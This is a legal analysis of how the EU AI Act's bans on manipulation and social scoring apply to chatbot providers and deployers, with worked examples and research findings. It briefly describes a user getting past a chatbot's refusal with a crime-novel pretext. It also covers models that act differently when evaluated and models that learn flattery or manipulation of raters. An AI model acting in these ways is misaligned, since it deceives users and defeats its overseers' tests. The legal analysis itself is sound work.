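Deployers must not use any AI system for a prohibited practice. The Commission also expects them not to bypass the provider's safeguards. Suppose ChatGPT refuses to write the threats, and the debt collector gets them anyway by pretending to need dialogue for a crime novel. That would make it much harder for the debt collector to blame OpenAI, though the trick would not in itself breach the ban on manipulation, which does not mention safeguards.

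A deployer is responsible even for misuse that nobody could have foreseen, because paragraph 14 of the guidelines counts such misuse as "use". The supplier's contract doesn't change this. For example, an employer who uses AI to infer how staff feel breaks the law whether or not the supplier's terms forbid it, unless the purpose is medical or safety-related.

A company also remains the deployer if it hires contractors to run the system, so the debt collector could not avoid the ban by paying a freelancer to operate the chatbot. Public bodies are deployers too, but each member state decides whether its authorities can fine them. The maximum fine for the EU's own institutions is €1.5 million.

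### What the provider must do

Providers must not release systems that are "reasonably likely to behave or be directly used" in a prohibited way. "Behave" covers a chatbot that deceives people without anyone asking it to, and "directly used" covers a customer who makes it do so. The European Commission does not explain "directly", but the word presumably excludes more remote help, such as a chatbot writing some of the code for somebody else's social scoring software.

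The Commission bases this duty on the words "placing on the market" and "putting into service", which appear in nearly all the bans. Those words would have little effect if only users could break the bans.

Providers must also build in "effective and verifiable" safeguards, but only against misuse they can reasonably foresee, and only where the safeguards are feasible and proportionate. For a chatbot, these might include technical filters and restrictions on use. Providers should also rule out prohibited practices in their terms of use and tell deployers what human oversight the system needs.

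If the debt collector misused ChatGPT in a way that OpenAI could not reasonably have foreseen, only the debt collector would be responsible. But false threats about debts are an old kind of fraud, so OpenAI could hardly call them unforeseeable. A new trick for getting around ChatGPT's filters might be unforeseeable at first, but not after users have published it.

The Commission says that a provider's duties continue after release and include monitoring and updating the system throughout its life. The wording of Article 5 only partly supports this. It prohibits releasing, first supplying and using certain systems, but does not mention leaving a flawed one on the market. A provider could argue that its system was lawful on the day of release and that Article 5 requires nothing more.

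The Act does not cover research and testing before a system is released, so a provider can experiment with manipulative techniques in the laboratory to learn how a chatbot might use them. This exclusion does not apply to testing in real-world conditions.

### When the provider cannot see the setting

Some bans depend on facts that a provider may have no way of knowing. The European Commission gives the example of a general-purpose system that can infer emotions. The ban on inferring emotions protects a shop's staff but not its customers, and it has exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The provider cannot tell from a voice recording whether the speaker is a customer or an employee, or why someone wants to know how the speaker feels.

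The Commission therefore asks less of providers in such cases. They can exclude the prohibited use in their terms and explain the ban in their instructions. They must also take "appropriate measures" once they learn that a particular customer is breaking the ban, for instance through a report or through checks on a system they run on their own platform. The Commission does not specify the measures, but closing the customer's account would be an obvious one.

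Providers may also have to monitor whether customers respect the restriction, depending on how they supply the system and what information they have. This must not become general monitoring of everything customers do. The Commission does not say whether that limit rules out an automated filter that scans every customer's conversations to catch the few who use the system for staff surveillance.

A provider's duty to act also depends on what it knows, so a provider that checks less for misuse will have to act on less of it. The guidelines do not specify how thoroughly a provider must check.

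The lighter duty applies in particular to the bans that the Commission describes as tied to a very specific purpose, such as those on crime prediction and live biometric identification. Manipulation is not among them, which makes sense because a provider can often recognise a threat or a lie in the chatbot's output. Social scoring is not among them either, which is harder to explain because whether a score is unlawful depends on where the data came from and how someone later treats the person, and a provider usually sees neither. Because of the words "in particular", a provider could argue that the lighter duty should also apply to social scoring.

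### Private users and criminals

People who use ChatGPT for private matters are not deployers. Article 2(10) exempts individuals from deployers' duties when they use AI for a purely personal, non-professional activity. The European Commission gives the examples of a person who uses facial recognition to guard their own front door and an autistic person who uses emotion recognition in private life. The exemption does not cover freelance work or any other activity that regularly earns the person money.

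According to the Commission, the exemption for personal use does not cover crime, even if the offender neither makes nor seeks money. Someone who uses ChatGPT to trick a neighbour out of their savings is therefore a deployer, and the ban on manipulation can apply. Other unlawful acts, such as breaches of data protection law, can still count as purely personal use. In those cases the AI Act's duties for deployers do not apply, but the law that was broken still does.

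The Commission gives brief reasons for concluding that crime is never purely personal. It treats "personal" and "non-professional" as separate conditions, so an unpaid activity is not automatically exempt. *Recital 13* (2024), part of the Act's preamble reproduced by the data protection company DATUREX, states that the use of an AI system may affect people other than the deployer. This gives the Commission's view a little support, since crimes usually have victims. But neither the recital nor the definition of a deployer mentions crime, so a court could disagree.

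The Commission's reading also makes the reach of the bans depend on criminal law, which differs between member states. Suppose a man uses a chatbot to write messages that gradually cut his partner off from her friends, until she has a breakdown. If controlling a partner in this way is a crime in his country, he would be a deployer and could breach the ban on manipulation, but otherwise he would be exempt.

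Exempting a private user does not change the provider's duties. The bans can then usually apply only to the provider, and only if it released a system that was reasonably likely to cause this kind of harm.

### Companies that build on another company's model

Suppose a start-up licenses a GPT model for a companion app and instructs the app's character to tell lonely users that it will die if they cancel their subscriptions. The start-up offers the app under its own name, so it is the provider and answers for how the app behaves.

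OpenAI's position depends on what it supplied. If it supplied only a model, Article 5 would not apply to it, although the separate rules for models would. If it supplied a system, with filters and other components around the model, section 2.7 would apply, because it covers systems meant for integration into other products. The start-up could then also be a deployer of OpenAI's system, since the European Commission says that using a system can include building it into one's own services.

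The more protection a seller adds around its model, the more likely it is to be supplying an AI system, and so to have duties under Article 5. This creates an odd incentive, because a company that sells the bare model could have fewer duties under the bans than a more careful competitor.

Under the Act's more detailed rule for high-risk systems, a company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its name on someone else's high-risk system, modifies the system substantially, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. Article 5 has no equivalent, so authorities have to rely on the ordinary definition of a provider and on the Commission's principle that each company should do what it is best placed to do. In the case of the companion app, that principle points fairly clearly to the start-up, which wrote the instruction. If the character had begun to threaten users without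 that instruction, OpenAI would be better placed to correct the model, but the start-up would still have to test its app and withdraw it if necessary.

### Free and open-source releases

The Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover systems that fall under Article 5. But once people have downloaded a system, its provider cannot see what they do with it, block their accounts or make them install an update. People can also retrain the system until it no longer refuses harmful requests. A deployer who does this bypasses its safeguards, which the European Commission tells deployers not to do.

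The provider's duties are less clear. An open-source provider cannot feasibly monitor use, so one reading is that it has to do less. Another is that it has to do more before release, because it cannot correct mistakes later. The Commission does not choose between these readings. The stricter one fits better with its view that safeguards should match the risk, but it could make some open releases very difficult.

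Many open releases are also bare models, which the bans do not cover. If a private person downloads one, runs it at home and uses it for manipulation that is harmful but not criminal, Article 5 may apply to nobody. The only other party it could apply to is whoever supplied the software that turned the model into a usable system.

### How likely is "reasonably likely"?

The European Commission gives no figure for "reasonably likely" and does not say what a provider should count. If a chatbot seriously manipulated someone in one conversation out of a million and handled ten million conversations a day, this would happen about ten times a day. The provider could correctly call the harm improbable in any single conversation, while an authority could correctly call it practically certain to happen on any given day.

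"Proportionate" is also open to interpretation. Suppose a filter blocks nine out of ten fraudulent debt letters but also one in fifty honest ones. If customers request 1,000 fraudulent letters and a million honest ones, the filter blocks 900 fraudulent letters and 20,000 honest ones. The Commission tells providers to balance risks and benefits, but this does not settle whether they must use the filter.

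Paragraph 57 adds that authorities should read the scope of the bans narrowly, because violations of them interfere most with the freedoms of others and lead to the highest fines. This conflicts somewhat with section 2.7, where the Commission interprets the provider's responsibility rather broadly. The ban on manipulation covers systems that "deploy" manipulative or deceptive techniques. On a narrow reading, ChatGPT does not deploy them merely because a debt collector can make it write threats, but under section 2.7 it may be enough that such use is reasonably likely. The Commission also says that courts must interpret the Act in the light of fundamental rights, which would often favour a broader reading to protect victims.

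The guidelines are not binding, so a court could reject section 2.7 altogether. They will probably still have some influence on decisions, because the Commission wrote them partly for national authorities and itself decides, in some cross-border cases, whether a system involves a prohibited practice.

There are good reasons to leave the standard flexible. Chatbots change quickly, and a figure chosen in February 2025 would probably be out of date by now. A safeguard that OpenAI can easily add to ChatGPT may be impossible for a company whose customers download its system. Providers might also train their systems to pass a fixed test and do nothing more. Negligence law has long relied on words such as "reasonable", and courts have worked out what they mean case by case. The Commission likewise wants authorities to judge each case on its facts, and calls its own examples "merely indicative".

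However, that method needs decided cases. Without them, cautious providers may block useful requests because they fear a fine of up to 7% of turnover, while careless ones may do very little to prevent misuse. The Commission could also have given more guidance without fixing a number, for example by saying whether providers should judge likelihood within a single conversation or across the whole service.

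Legislators have since been more specific about AI-made sexual images. The bans they added in 2026 come with a safeguard test in the text of the Act, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, from the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that the amendment's preamble discusses measures such as refusal training and prompt moderation. Providers could argue that legislators would have put such a test in the older bans if they had wanted one there. Authorities could reply that the new test confirms the Commission's approach.

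### Revisions and enforcement

The Commission promised to review the guidelines regularly in light of experience and changes in technology. On 2 December 2026 it published draft guidelines on the new bans and opened them for comment until 8 January 2027. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* says the draft complements the existing guidelines, so the 2025 text remains in use.

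Enforcement had given little guidance by the spring of 2026. According to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026), no formal enforcement action over a prohibited practice had been reported by April. The wiki attributes this to national authorities not having the power to impose fines until August 2026. But the Act's provisions on fines for prohibited practices had applied since August 2025, so the slow start of national enforcement is a more likely reason.

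## When is manipulation by a chatbot banned?

With no decided cases to go by, anyone applying the ban on manipulation has to work from its wording and from the Commission's 2025 guidelines. Both leave most of a chatbot's influence on people alone. A chatbot may argue, sympathise and recommend products. Under Article 5(1)(a), its influence becomes a prohibited practice only if four conditions are all met:

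1. Someone places the system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead to a decision those people would not otherwise have taken.
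4. The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission also requires a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, treats this link as a fifth condition. It considers the threshold high and parts of it highly subjective.

### The technique

The Act does not define the three kinds of technique, so the European Commission offers its own definitions. Subliminal techniques influence people without their noticing, for example by flashing an image too quickly for them to see. A chatbot that only writes text has few ways to do this. But the Commission also counts misdirection as subliminal, that is, drawing attention to one thing so that people miss another. A chatbot could perhaps do that by burying a warning in cheerful advice.

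Purposefully manipulative techniques aim to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, typically by exploiting biases or psychological weaknesses. A technique can qualify even if people notice it, as long as they cannot resist it. For example, a system might use someone's personal data to write messages that exploit their particular weaknesses.

Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. A user who knows that a chatbot is a machine can still believe its false claim that an investment is safe.

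### The distorted decision

The ban applies only if the system substantially reduces people's ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission describes an informed decision as one based on knowledge of the options, their risks and benefits, and the system's possible effects on behaviour.

The Commission borrows part of its test from EU consumer law. Under that law, an authority only has to prove that a misleading advertisement was likely to affect the decision of an average consumer, someone reasonably well informed and observant, not that it changed anyone's behaviour. The average-consumer test works for an advertisement that everyone sees, but a chatbot writes different replies to each user, so the Commission also allows authorities to consider the effect on a specific person.

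The hardest part to prove may be that the person would otherwise have decided differently, because nobody can rerun the conversation using a more honest chatbot and see what the same user does. Chat logs can help if they show someone's plans changing after particular replies.

### The harm

The European Commission sets no minimum amount of money or degree of injury for physical, psychological or financial harm. It tells authorities to consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Serious damage to someone's health is severe enough for the ban to apply, but bruises and temporary discomfort normally aren't.

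Harm that has not happened yet can also count if it is reasonably likely. The Commission then asks whether the provider or deployer could have foreseen the harm and what they did to prevent it. If a user becomes depressed because of events that the chatbot has no information about, the ban does not apply.

### Chatbots that nobody meant to be manipulative

A chatbot can learn to manipulate people during training, though few companies set out to build one that does. Its training text may contain many examples of manipulation. Developers also commonly train models on people's ratings of their answers, and a model can get better ratings by manipulating the raters. The European Commission says the ban can cover manipulation learned in either way, even if no human intended it.

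The same applies to learned deception. One of the Commission's examples is a system that recognises when it is being evaluated, stops its undesired behaviour and resumes it afterwards.

Manipulation that is "merely incidental" is exempt from the ban if the company has taken appropriate precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. The Commission does not explain what makes manipulation incidental. An isolated manipulative reply probably counts, but pleading with users whenever they mention cancelling a subscription probably does not, even if the chatbot's developers never asked for this.

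Article 5 itself contains no exception for careful providers. The Commission infers one from the words "purposefully" and "reasonably likely". A court could disagree and decide, for example, that precautions should reduce the fine but not excuse the breach.

Hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots produce by mistake, usually fall outside the ban as well. The Future of Privacy Forum summarises the rule as an exemption for providers that have warned their users. The European Commission is stricter. It also mentions safeguards that minimise false answers, and says the system should not be intended for, or deployed in, sensitive contexts such as health, education or elections. This last condition is hard to apply to general-purpose chatbots, because people ask them about health and politics whether or not the provider recommends it. The Commission does not say whether a private user's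 medical question means the chatbot has been "deployed" in healthcare.

The Commission's clearest example of unintended manipulation is a well-being chatbot that is meant to help people live healthily but exploits some users' weaknesses and encourages them to exercise hard without rest or water. The chatbot falls under the ban if some of these users can be expected to follow its advice and suffer serious harm such as a heart attack. Good intentions do not exempt a provider that failed to take suitable precautions.

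### Persuasion and companion apps

The ban does not cover lawful persuasion. According to the European Commission, persuasion is done openly, uses relevant and accurate information, and leaves people free to choose. Manipulation is usually covert and often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. An app may also use subliminal techniques to teach a language if its users know about them and freely consent.

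These descriptions fit clear cases better than borderline ones. For example, an advertisement may be accurate but still appeal to people's insecurities and mostly benefit the seller. The Commission says only that advertising is not manipulative in itself.

Researchers have also had trouble distinguishing persuasion from manipulation. Kong (2025), in *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI*, describes rational persuasion as influence through reason, evidence and sound argument. Kong cites a definition of manipulation that requires intent, as does the one Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius used, so it is narrower than the Act's ban. Kong found no collection of texts labelled as rational persuasion or manipulation, and planned to label about 1,000 online comments of each kind. Without such collections, it is difficult to build a reliable automatic test for manipulation that a provider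 could run before releasing a chatbot.

Whether the ban covers a companion app, which offers users an artificial friend or partner, depends largely on how the app affects them. The Commission gives two examples of apps with human-like features and emotional appeal. One makes users emotionally dependent and may contribute to suicidal behaviour, which illustrates the kind of psychological harm the ban covers. The other makes users more engaged but is not likely to cause unhealthy attachment or serious harm, so it is outside the ban. The two could look identical at release, so a provider may learn which one it has built only by watching how people use it.

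Some techniques are easier to spot. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) identifies emotional tactics that companion apps use when people try to say goodbye. Such a tactic may well be manipulative, but keeping someone in a chat for ten more minutes is not significant harm. An authority would have to show that it did more damage over time, for example by making a user lose sleep or friends. The mental health app Flourish showed no evidence of emotional manipulation, which makes it harder for other providers to argue that such tactics are unavoidable.

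It is less certain which of the Act's other categories companion apps belong in. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) considers whether they might count as emotion recognition systems or fall under the rules for general-purpose models. The answer matters little for the ban on manipulation, which applies to systems of every category.

### What changes for vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a social or economic situation. This ban also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but an authority does not have to identify a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique, or prove that the person became appreciably less able to make an informed decision. The European Commission explains that the people this ban protects are already less able to make such decisions or defend themselves.

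Suppose a companion app tells a 15-year-old and a 40-year-old that it will be heartbroken if they log off, and both start skipping meals and sleep to keep talking. For the adult, an authority would have to show that this was a manipulative technique and seriously impaired the user's judgement. The authority could focus the teenager's case on whether the app exploited a child's tendency to form attachments. Harm to the teenager would also be easier to establish, because the Commission considers some risks acceptable for adults but not for children.

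The ban also protects older people and people with long-term physical, mental, intellectual or sensory impairments. One of the Commission's examples is a therapy chatbot that exploits its users' mental disabilities to sell them expensive medical products. The social and economic category includes ethnic or religious minorities and people in extreme poverty. Temporary situations such as unemployment, heavy debt or being a migrant may also count.

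Loneliness does not count as a vulnerability under Article 5(1)(b), because anyone can experience it. This leaves out many of the people whom a companion app could harm most, unless they are also young, old, disabled or in a difficult social or economic situation. Those left out can still rely on Article 5(1)(a), but its conditions are stricter.

A system must also make use of the vulnerability. A chatbot that is merely hard for blind people to use does not exploit their disability. If manipulation works on people regardless of their vulnerabilities, the Commission says Article 5(1)(a) should take precedence.

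### A worked example: flattery

Suppose a man whose marriage has just ended talks to a general-purpose chatbot every night. He says that his antidepressants make him feel like someone else and that his doctor doesn't listen. The chatbot replies that he knows his own body better than any doctor, and that trusting himself takes courage. After three weeks he abruptly stops taking the tablets, and ten days later he is in hospital.

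The first condition is easy, since the provider placed the chatbot on the market.

It is harder to show that the chatbot used a banned technique. He can read every word, so the flattery is not subliminal. Telling him that stopping suddenly was safe would be deceptive, but praise alone is harder to classify. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) describes how training on people's ratings can reward a model for sounding agreeable instead of being right. An authority could therefore argue that the chatbot had learned flattery as a manipulative technique. The provider would probably reply that the flattery was incidental and point to its precautions.

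Next, the authority would have to show that the chatbot seriously impaired his ability to decide. This is plausible if the chatbot praised his courage for three weeks and never mentioned the risks of stopping, but much less so if it regularly told him to speak to his doctor first.

The provider could also say that the user already disliked the tablets and would have stopped anyway. The authority might be able to decide the case from the logs. If they show that he first planned to ask for a lower dose, then gave up that plan after the chatbot praised his independence, the authority has some evidence that he took a decision he would not otherwise have taken.

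A hospital stay is significant harm. The provider did not cause his divorce, but he told the chatbot about it, so it was not a hidden outside cause. A provider could foresee that distressed people would ask a popular chatbot about medication.

Article 5(1)(a) fits this case better than Article 5(1)(b). Article 5(1)(b) could apply if his depression is long-term, because it may then count as a disability, but a chatbot that flatters everyone in the same way probably does not exploit his depression in particular. Under Article 5(1)(a), the result would depend mainly on the provider's precautions. If the provider's own tests had revealed the flattery and it had done little to fix the problem, the authority would have a fairly strong case.

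### How persuasive are chatbots?

Researchers have measured how much chatbots change people's minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as targets of persuasion. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a human, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

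AI shifted opinions by about 13 points more than the control conversation. Ordinary people shifted them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite debaters by 8.3, although the debaters had chosen the topics and the researchers paid them to prepare. After about eight hours of coaching, the debaters reached 9.7 points, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

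The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also very bad at noticing when a larger share of the claims was false.

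In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to AI gave 21 pence more on average than the control group, while those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

These results are good evidence that chatbots can lead people to decisions they would not otherwise have made. The control group shows roughly what people would have done without the persuasion, which an authority cannot see in an individual case. But the results do not show that anyone became less able to make an informed decision. Someone who gives money to a charity after hearing accurate facts about it has arguably made a better informed decision. False claims could count as deceptive techniques, but even then, neither a new opinion about public policy nor the loss of a few pence is significant harm.

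AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. Fading matters less if the person has already made a decision that is hard to reverse, such as signing a loan or stopping a treatment.

### Does hidden persuasion work?

In those experiments, participants had agreed to discuss the topic. The ban is aimed more at influence that people don't notice. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this kind of influence on 3,160 American voters in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and let people get used to it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other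 participants used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would shift the vote by 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, and the open conversation would shift it by 21.

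The hidden arguments rarely appeared. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested questions to steer users toward the subject. When the arguments did appear, they had little effect, perhaps because they were short. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were a little less willing to keep using it.

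A company that did this in the EU could meet some of the conditions of the ban. Its instructions would be secret, and their objective would be to change people's views without telling them. The small effect would not necessarily be a defence, because the objective alone can be enough. But Velez and colleagues measured opinions, not harmful decisions, and a slight change in someone's view of basic income does not harm anyone. The Future of Privacy Forum similarly argues that political targeting could affect people significantly, in the sense of data protection law, without causing them significant harm.

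The most persuasive method the two studies measured was an open argument full of facts, which is close to what the Commission calls lawful persuasion. Hidden influence, the ban's main target, had very little effect. But the studies do not show that hidden manipulation is harmless. Velez and colleagues deliberately restrained their chatbot, told participants that they were in a study and tested only one political issue. A company could train a model to be more persuasive instead of only giving it instructions. Neither study followed distressed people who confide in a chatbot for months, and average effects can hide serious harm to a few people.

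### Can misleading answers escape the ban?

Li and colleagues argue that the ban misses a large part of the problem. A chatbot can mislead people without saying anything false, by choosing which facts to mention, agreeing too readily or making one opinion sound like the general view. They think such answers are not banned because the Act covers only manipulation that is intentional, subliminal and appreciably harmful. They take the Act's word "purposefully" to suggest that an authority would need absolute proof of a manipulative purpose.

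The ban covers manipulative and deceptive techniques, and it can apply because of their effect even if the provider didn't intend it. Accuracy doesn't automatically protect a provider either. The European Commission's definition of deception includes misleading information, and the Commission notes that under consumer law even accurate information can mislead if it is presented in the wrong way. A chatbot that truthfully lists the benefits of a risky investment but leaves out the risk could therefore be deceptive.

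The objection is stronger when it comes to harm. Li and colleagues mention users who reported that ChatGPT had suggested a nutrition programme, with a link, during a conversation about sushi. An OpenAI engineer attributed such cases to hallucination. Whatever the cause, nobody suffers significant harm from an unwanted link, or from millions of slightly one-sided answers, even if together those answers change what people believe. The "merely incidental" exception may protect providers further, since much of this bias comes from ordinary training rather than any particular technique.

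A narrower rule could cover some of these cases without requiring proof of harm. Figueroa (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, proposes banning undisclosed promotional content in emotional or relationship-like conversations with chatbots. An authority would only have to show that the chatbot had advertised something without saying so. The ban would not help with flattery or one-sided political answers, where there may be nothing to disclose.

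### Complaints and lawsuits

The best-known legal disputes about companion chatbots rely on laws other than the AI Act. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report by a Sciences Po law clinic with the European consumer organisation BEUC, describes several American lawsuits. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company Character AI after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had fallen in love with one of its chatbots. She alleges that the product lacked proper safeguards. Other families have brought similar claims against Character AI, and *Raine v OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, concerns ChatGPT.

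Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind the companion app Replika, €5 million in May 2025. It found that Luka had no proper legal basis for processing personal data and did not check users' ages well enough. In Belgium, the campaign group SAICC complained about Chai Research, which makes a companion app, to the data protection authority and the economy ministry's consumer contact point. SAICC's *The risks of AI companion chatbots*, which dates from before the AI Act was final, explains the case against the company.

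BEUC doubts that Article 5 would have helped much, because manipulative practices are hard to define and the requirement of significant harm often excludes psychological harm. The second reason is only partly right, because psychological harm can count without a physical injury. But it is harder to measure, and a provider can often blame other causes in the user's life. In the report's tests of three chatbots, for example, Replika had strong safeguards against dangerous content but still encouraged dependency, which may take months to cause harm.

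The ban will probably be easiest for authorities to apply in cases of self-harm. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's page *Prohibited practices* lists chatbots that promote self-harm as an example of harmful manipulation. National authorities have not had long to bring such a case. The Act's provisions on fines began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission wrote in a 2026 review of the bans that the rules on enforcing them would apply only from 2 August 2026. Anyone can now complain to a national authority. The AI Office also takes complaints and may pass them on to the national authority if the complainant agrees, according to the Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*.

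## When does rating people with a general-purpose model become social scoring?

Social scoring is harder to recognise in a chatbot's replies than manipulation, because the reply may be only a rating such as "4 out of 10". Whether that rating is legal depends on where the data came from and how someone uses the rating.

The European Commission divides the ban in Article 5(1)(c) into three conditions in its 2025 guidelines, and all three must apply:

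1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The provider intends the system, or someone uses it, to evaluate or classify people over a certain period of time, based on their social behaviour or their personal or personality characteristics.
3. The resulting score leads, or could lead, to bad treatment. The treatment must either occur in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or be unjustified or out of proportion to the person's behaviour.

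The Act's phrase "for the evaluation or classification" best fits products built to score people, but as the Commission reads it, a general-purpose chatbot can meet the second condition once someone uses it to score people.

### What the conditions mean

Evaluating people involves some judgement about them, but classifying them may require no more than sorting them by age or height. The score can be a number, a ranking or a label.

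Social behaviour includes volunteering, paying debts and obeying traffic rules. Personal characteristics include income, health, address, type of car and reliability. They also include characteristics that an AI system only infers or predicts.

The Commission takes "over a certain period of time" to mean that the data must cover a period of time. A one-time rating based on a very specific context is not enough. Data collected over time by cameras and motion sensors in a refugee camp could qualify if the authority uses it to judge which migrants might abscond.

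Bad treatment can be either "unfavourable" or "detrimental". Unfavourable treatment means treating someone worse than others, for example by singling them out for a fraud inspection, even if this does them no particular harm. Detrimental treatment involves some harm. Rewarding some people can also count as bad treatment because it leaves others worse off, for instance when some applicants get priority for housing.

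The score does not have to be the only cause of the treatment, but the AI's output must play a sufficiently important role. The organisation that produces the score does not have to be the one that acts on it.

### The Commission's examples

The guidelines give examples of both prohibited and lawful scoring:

| Field | Prohibited | Outside the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | A life insurer gets people's spending data from a bank and uses it to refuse them or raise their premiums | An insurer raises a driver's premium in proportion to the risk after a device in the car records speeding |
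| Credit | A credit agency decides on a housing loan using unrelated personal characteristics | A lender looks at income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and follows consumer law |
| Benefits | A welfare agency estimates the risk of fraud from a spouse's nationality or behaviour on social platforms | The agency uses lawfully collected data that is relevant to the benefit |
| Rewards and penalties | A municipality withdraws benefits from "less trustworthy" residents, partly because of late library books | A shopping platform offers faster returns to customers who buy a lot and send little back |

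The insurance examples suggest that data can count as unrelated to something it helps predict. Someone's spending on cigarettes might well help predict their life expectancy. The Commission calls the spending data unrelated to life insurance but does not explain why, so an insurer could dispute this.

An authority also cannot tell from the technology alone whether a rating is social scoring. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) describes credit scoring and social scoring as methodologically similar, and notes that much research on credit scoring uses more than financial data. The authority therefore has to look at the data and the consequences.

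Whether a rating counts as social scoring is clearest where another law lists the data an organisation may use. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive, for example, requires lenders to assess borrowers on their financial and economic circumstances and forbids them to take information from social networks. The Commission mentions no such list for landlords.

### A worked example: the landlord

Suppose a landlord has twenty applicants for a flat. He copies each applicant's social media posts from the past two years into a general-purpose chatbot and asks it to rate from 1 to 10 how reliable each would be as a tenant. He rejects the five with the lowest ratings, including a nurse who has always paid her rent on time. The chatbot gave her a 3 because of her captions on party photos and her angry posts about a former employer.

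The landlord is using an AI system, and he can't rely on the exemption for personal activities because he regularly earns money from letting flats. He is also clearly evaluating people, since the chatbot infers their reliability, a personal characteristic, from their social behaviour.

He asked for numbers, which are the most obvious kind of score. A written judgement such as "likely to be unreliable" would probably count too, because it labels the person. *Tenant Application Screening*, published by RICS, a professional body for surveyors, describes tools that give a risk score, a traffic-light rating or a list of concerns and leave the decision to the landlord.

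The case would be harder if the chatbot gave the landlord three paragraphs of mixed impressions and he ranked the applicants himself. He could argue that the score was his own, and an authority would have to decide whether the chatbot's text had played a sufficiently important role in producing it.

The landlord's best defence is probably the Act's phrase "over a certain period of time". It follows the words "evaluation or classification", so he could argue that the scoring itself has to continue for a while, whereas he sent one prompt per applicant and got each answer in seconds. But then anyone could avoid the ban by scoring each person only once, and the European Commission warns against circumvention. On the Commission's reading, two years of posts about work, friends and holidays would probably be enough, but a single post from that morning probably would not.

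Refusing someone a flat is detrimental treatment, and here it follows directly from the score. The applicants wrote their posts for friends or the public, in a context unrelated to renting. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought the 2021 draft would probably prohibit automated social media checks in public employment for a similar reason.

Some posts may be relevant to a landlord, though. If an applicant had boasted online about leaving a flat without paying the rent, the post would come from an unrelated context but be important evidence of how they behave as a tenant. The Commission considers both where data came from and whether it has an apparent connection to the purpose, but does not say what happens when these two factors lead to different conclusions.

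The landlord has probably broken the ban either way, because refusing the nurse a home over party photos and complaints about an employer is also out of proportion to her behaviour.

### Changing the facts

Suppose a bank gives the same chatbot two years of a customer's repayment records, asks for a rating from 1 to 10 and refuses a loan because the rating is low. The bank is also evaluating someone's behaviour over time and leaving them worse off. But repayment records come from a context related to lending, and refusing a loan to someone who has repeatedly failed to repay is usually proportionate. The bank's rating is outside the ban if it also complies with consumer credit law. If the bank added the customer's social media posts, it would break the rule against using information from social networks and find it much harder to argue that its scoring was lawful.

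A welfare office that runs benefit recipients' posts through the chatbot every month would be in a worse position than the landlord. The repeated checks clearly meet the ban's requirement that people be evaluated over a period of time. If the office inspects the people with the lowest scores for fraud, that is unfavourable treatment even if they all keep their benefits. If the office instead compared recipients' declared income with their payroll records each month, it would still be monitoring them, but with data relevant to the benefit.

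The landlord could instead ask for references from previous landlords and have the chatbot rate only the applicants' records of paying rent. Refusing someone who recently left several months' rent unpaid would probably be justified. If a student rates applicants for the spare room in a shared flat and earns nothing from it, the choice is probably a personal, non-professional activity, so the ban would not apply to the student, whatever data the chatbot used.

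### What can the provider see?

A provider learns much less from testing a chatbot for social scoring than from testing it for threats or flattery. If the nurse had pasted her own posts into the chatbot to find out what a landlord might think of her, she might have received the same rating of 3, and nobody would have broken the law.

The European Commission expects providers and deployers, each within their own responsibilities, to show during an inspection that their scoring is legitimate, including that the system processes only data related to the context in which the score is used. But the provider of a general-purpose model rarely sees where the posts a user pastes in came from, or what happened to the applicant being rated. Unlike a company that sells credit-scoring software, OpenAI cannot document the data sources, because users choose what to paste into ChatGPT.

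The Commission also says the link between a score and bad treatment can exist if the system is merely "capable of" producing such treatment. Almost any chatbot can rate people, so a literal reading could make it illegal to release one. The Commission's general "reasonably likely" test for providers is more workable.

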